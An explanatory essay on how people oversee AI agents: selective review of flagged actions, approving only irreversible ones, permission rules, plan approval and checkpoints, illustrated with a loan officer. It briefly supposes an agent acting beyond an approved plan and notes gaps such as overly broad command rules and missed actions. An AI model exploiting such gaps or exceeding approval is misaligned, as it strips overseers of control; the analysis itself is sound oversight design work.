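*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, based on a simulation of a reviewer who gets tired, that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions. Suppose 10 of an agent's 200 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who has to approve all 200 might catch only one. If software picks out 20 actions that include 8 of the dangerous ones, and she reads them carefully enough to catch 60% of those 8, she stops about 5. This works only if the software is good at picking out dangerous actions, since she never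 sees the two it missed.

People who step in only when needed can save their attention for the moments that seem to require it. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that it matters more whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. The company sells such an agent, and its evidence comes mostly from programming, where, as it notes, people can test and compare software before releasing it. But a loan officer may need as much expertise to check an assessment as to make one, and may not spot a mistake by watching the agent work.

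The two approaches can cover different actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If only irreversible actions needed approval, the officer would have to review 8 of the 1,000 actions a day at that rate, and could spend several minutes on each. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests a similar division in which low-risk actions proceed, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed.

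Rules that let an agent run some commands without asking have to be narrow to be useful. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written such rules. Most of these rules covered tools such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they allowed far more than they appeared to.

People can also approve larger decisions instead of individual steps. Claude Code can present a plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, which suggests they gave plans more thought, though plans may also contain more to object to. A plan can't cover everything the agent will find, so approval of a plan to prepare a loan offer shouldn't count as permission to send one on different terms.

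*From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends saving checkpoints, because fewer actions need approval if developers can undo them. A checkpoint can restore a deleted file, but it cannot take back a loan offer that the applicant has accepted.
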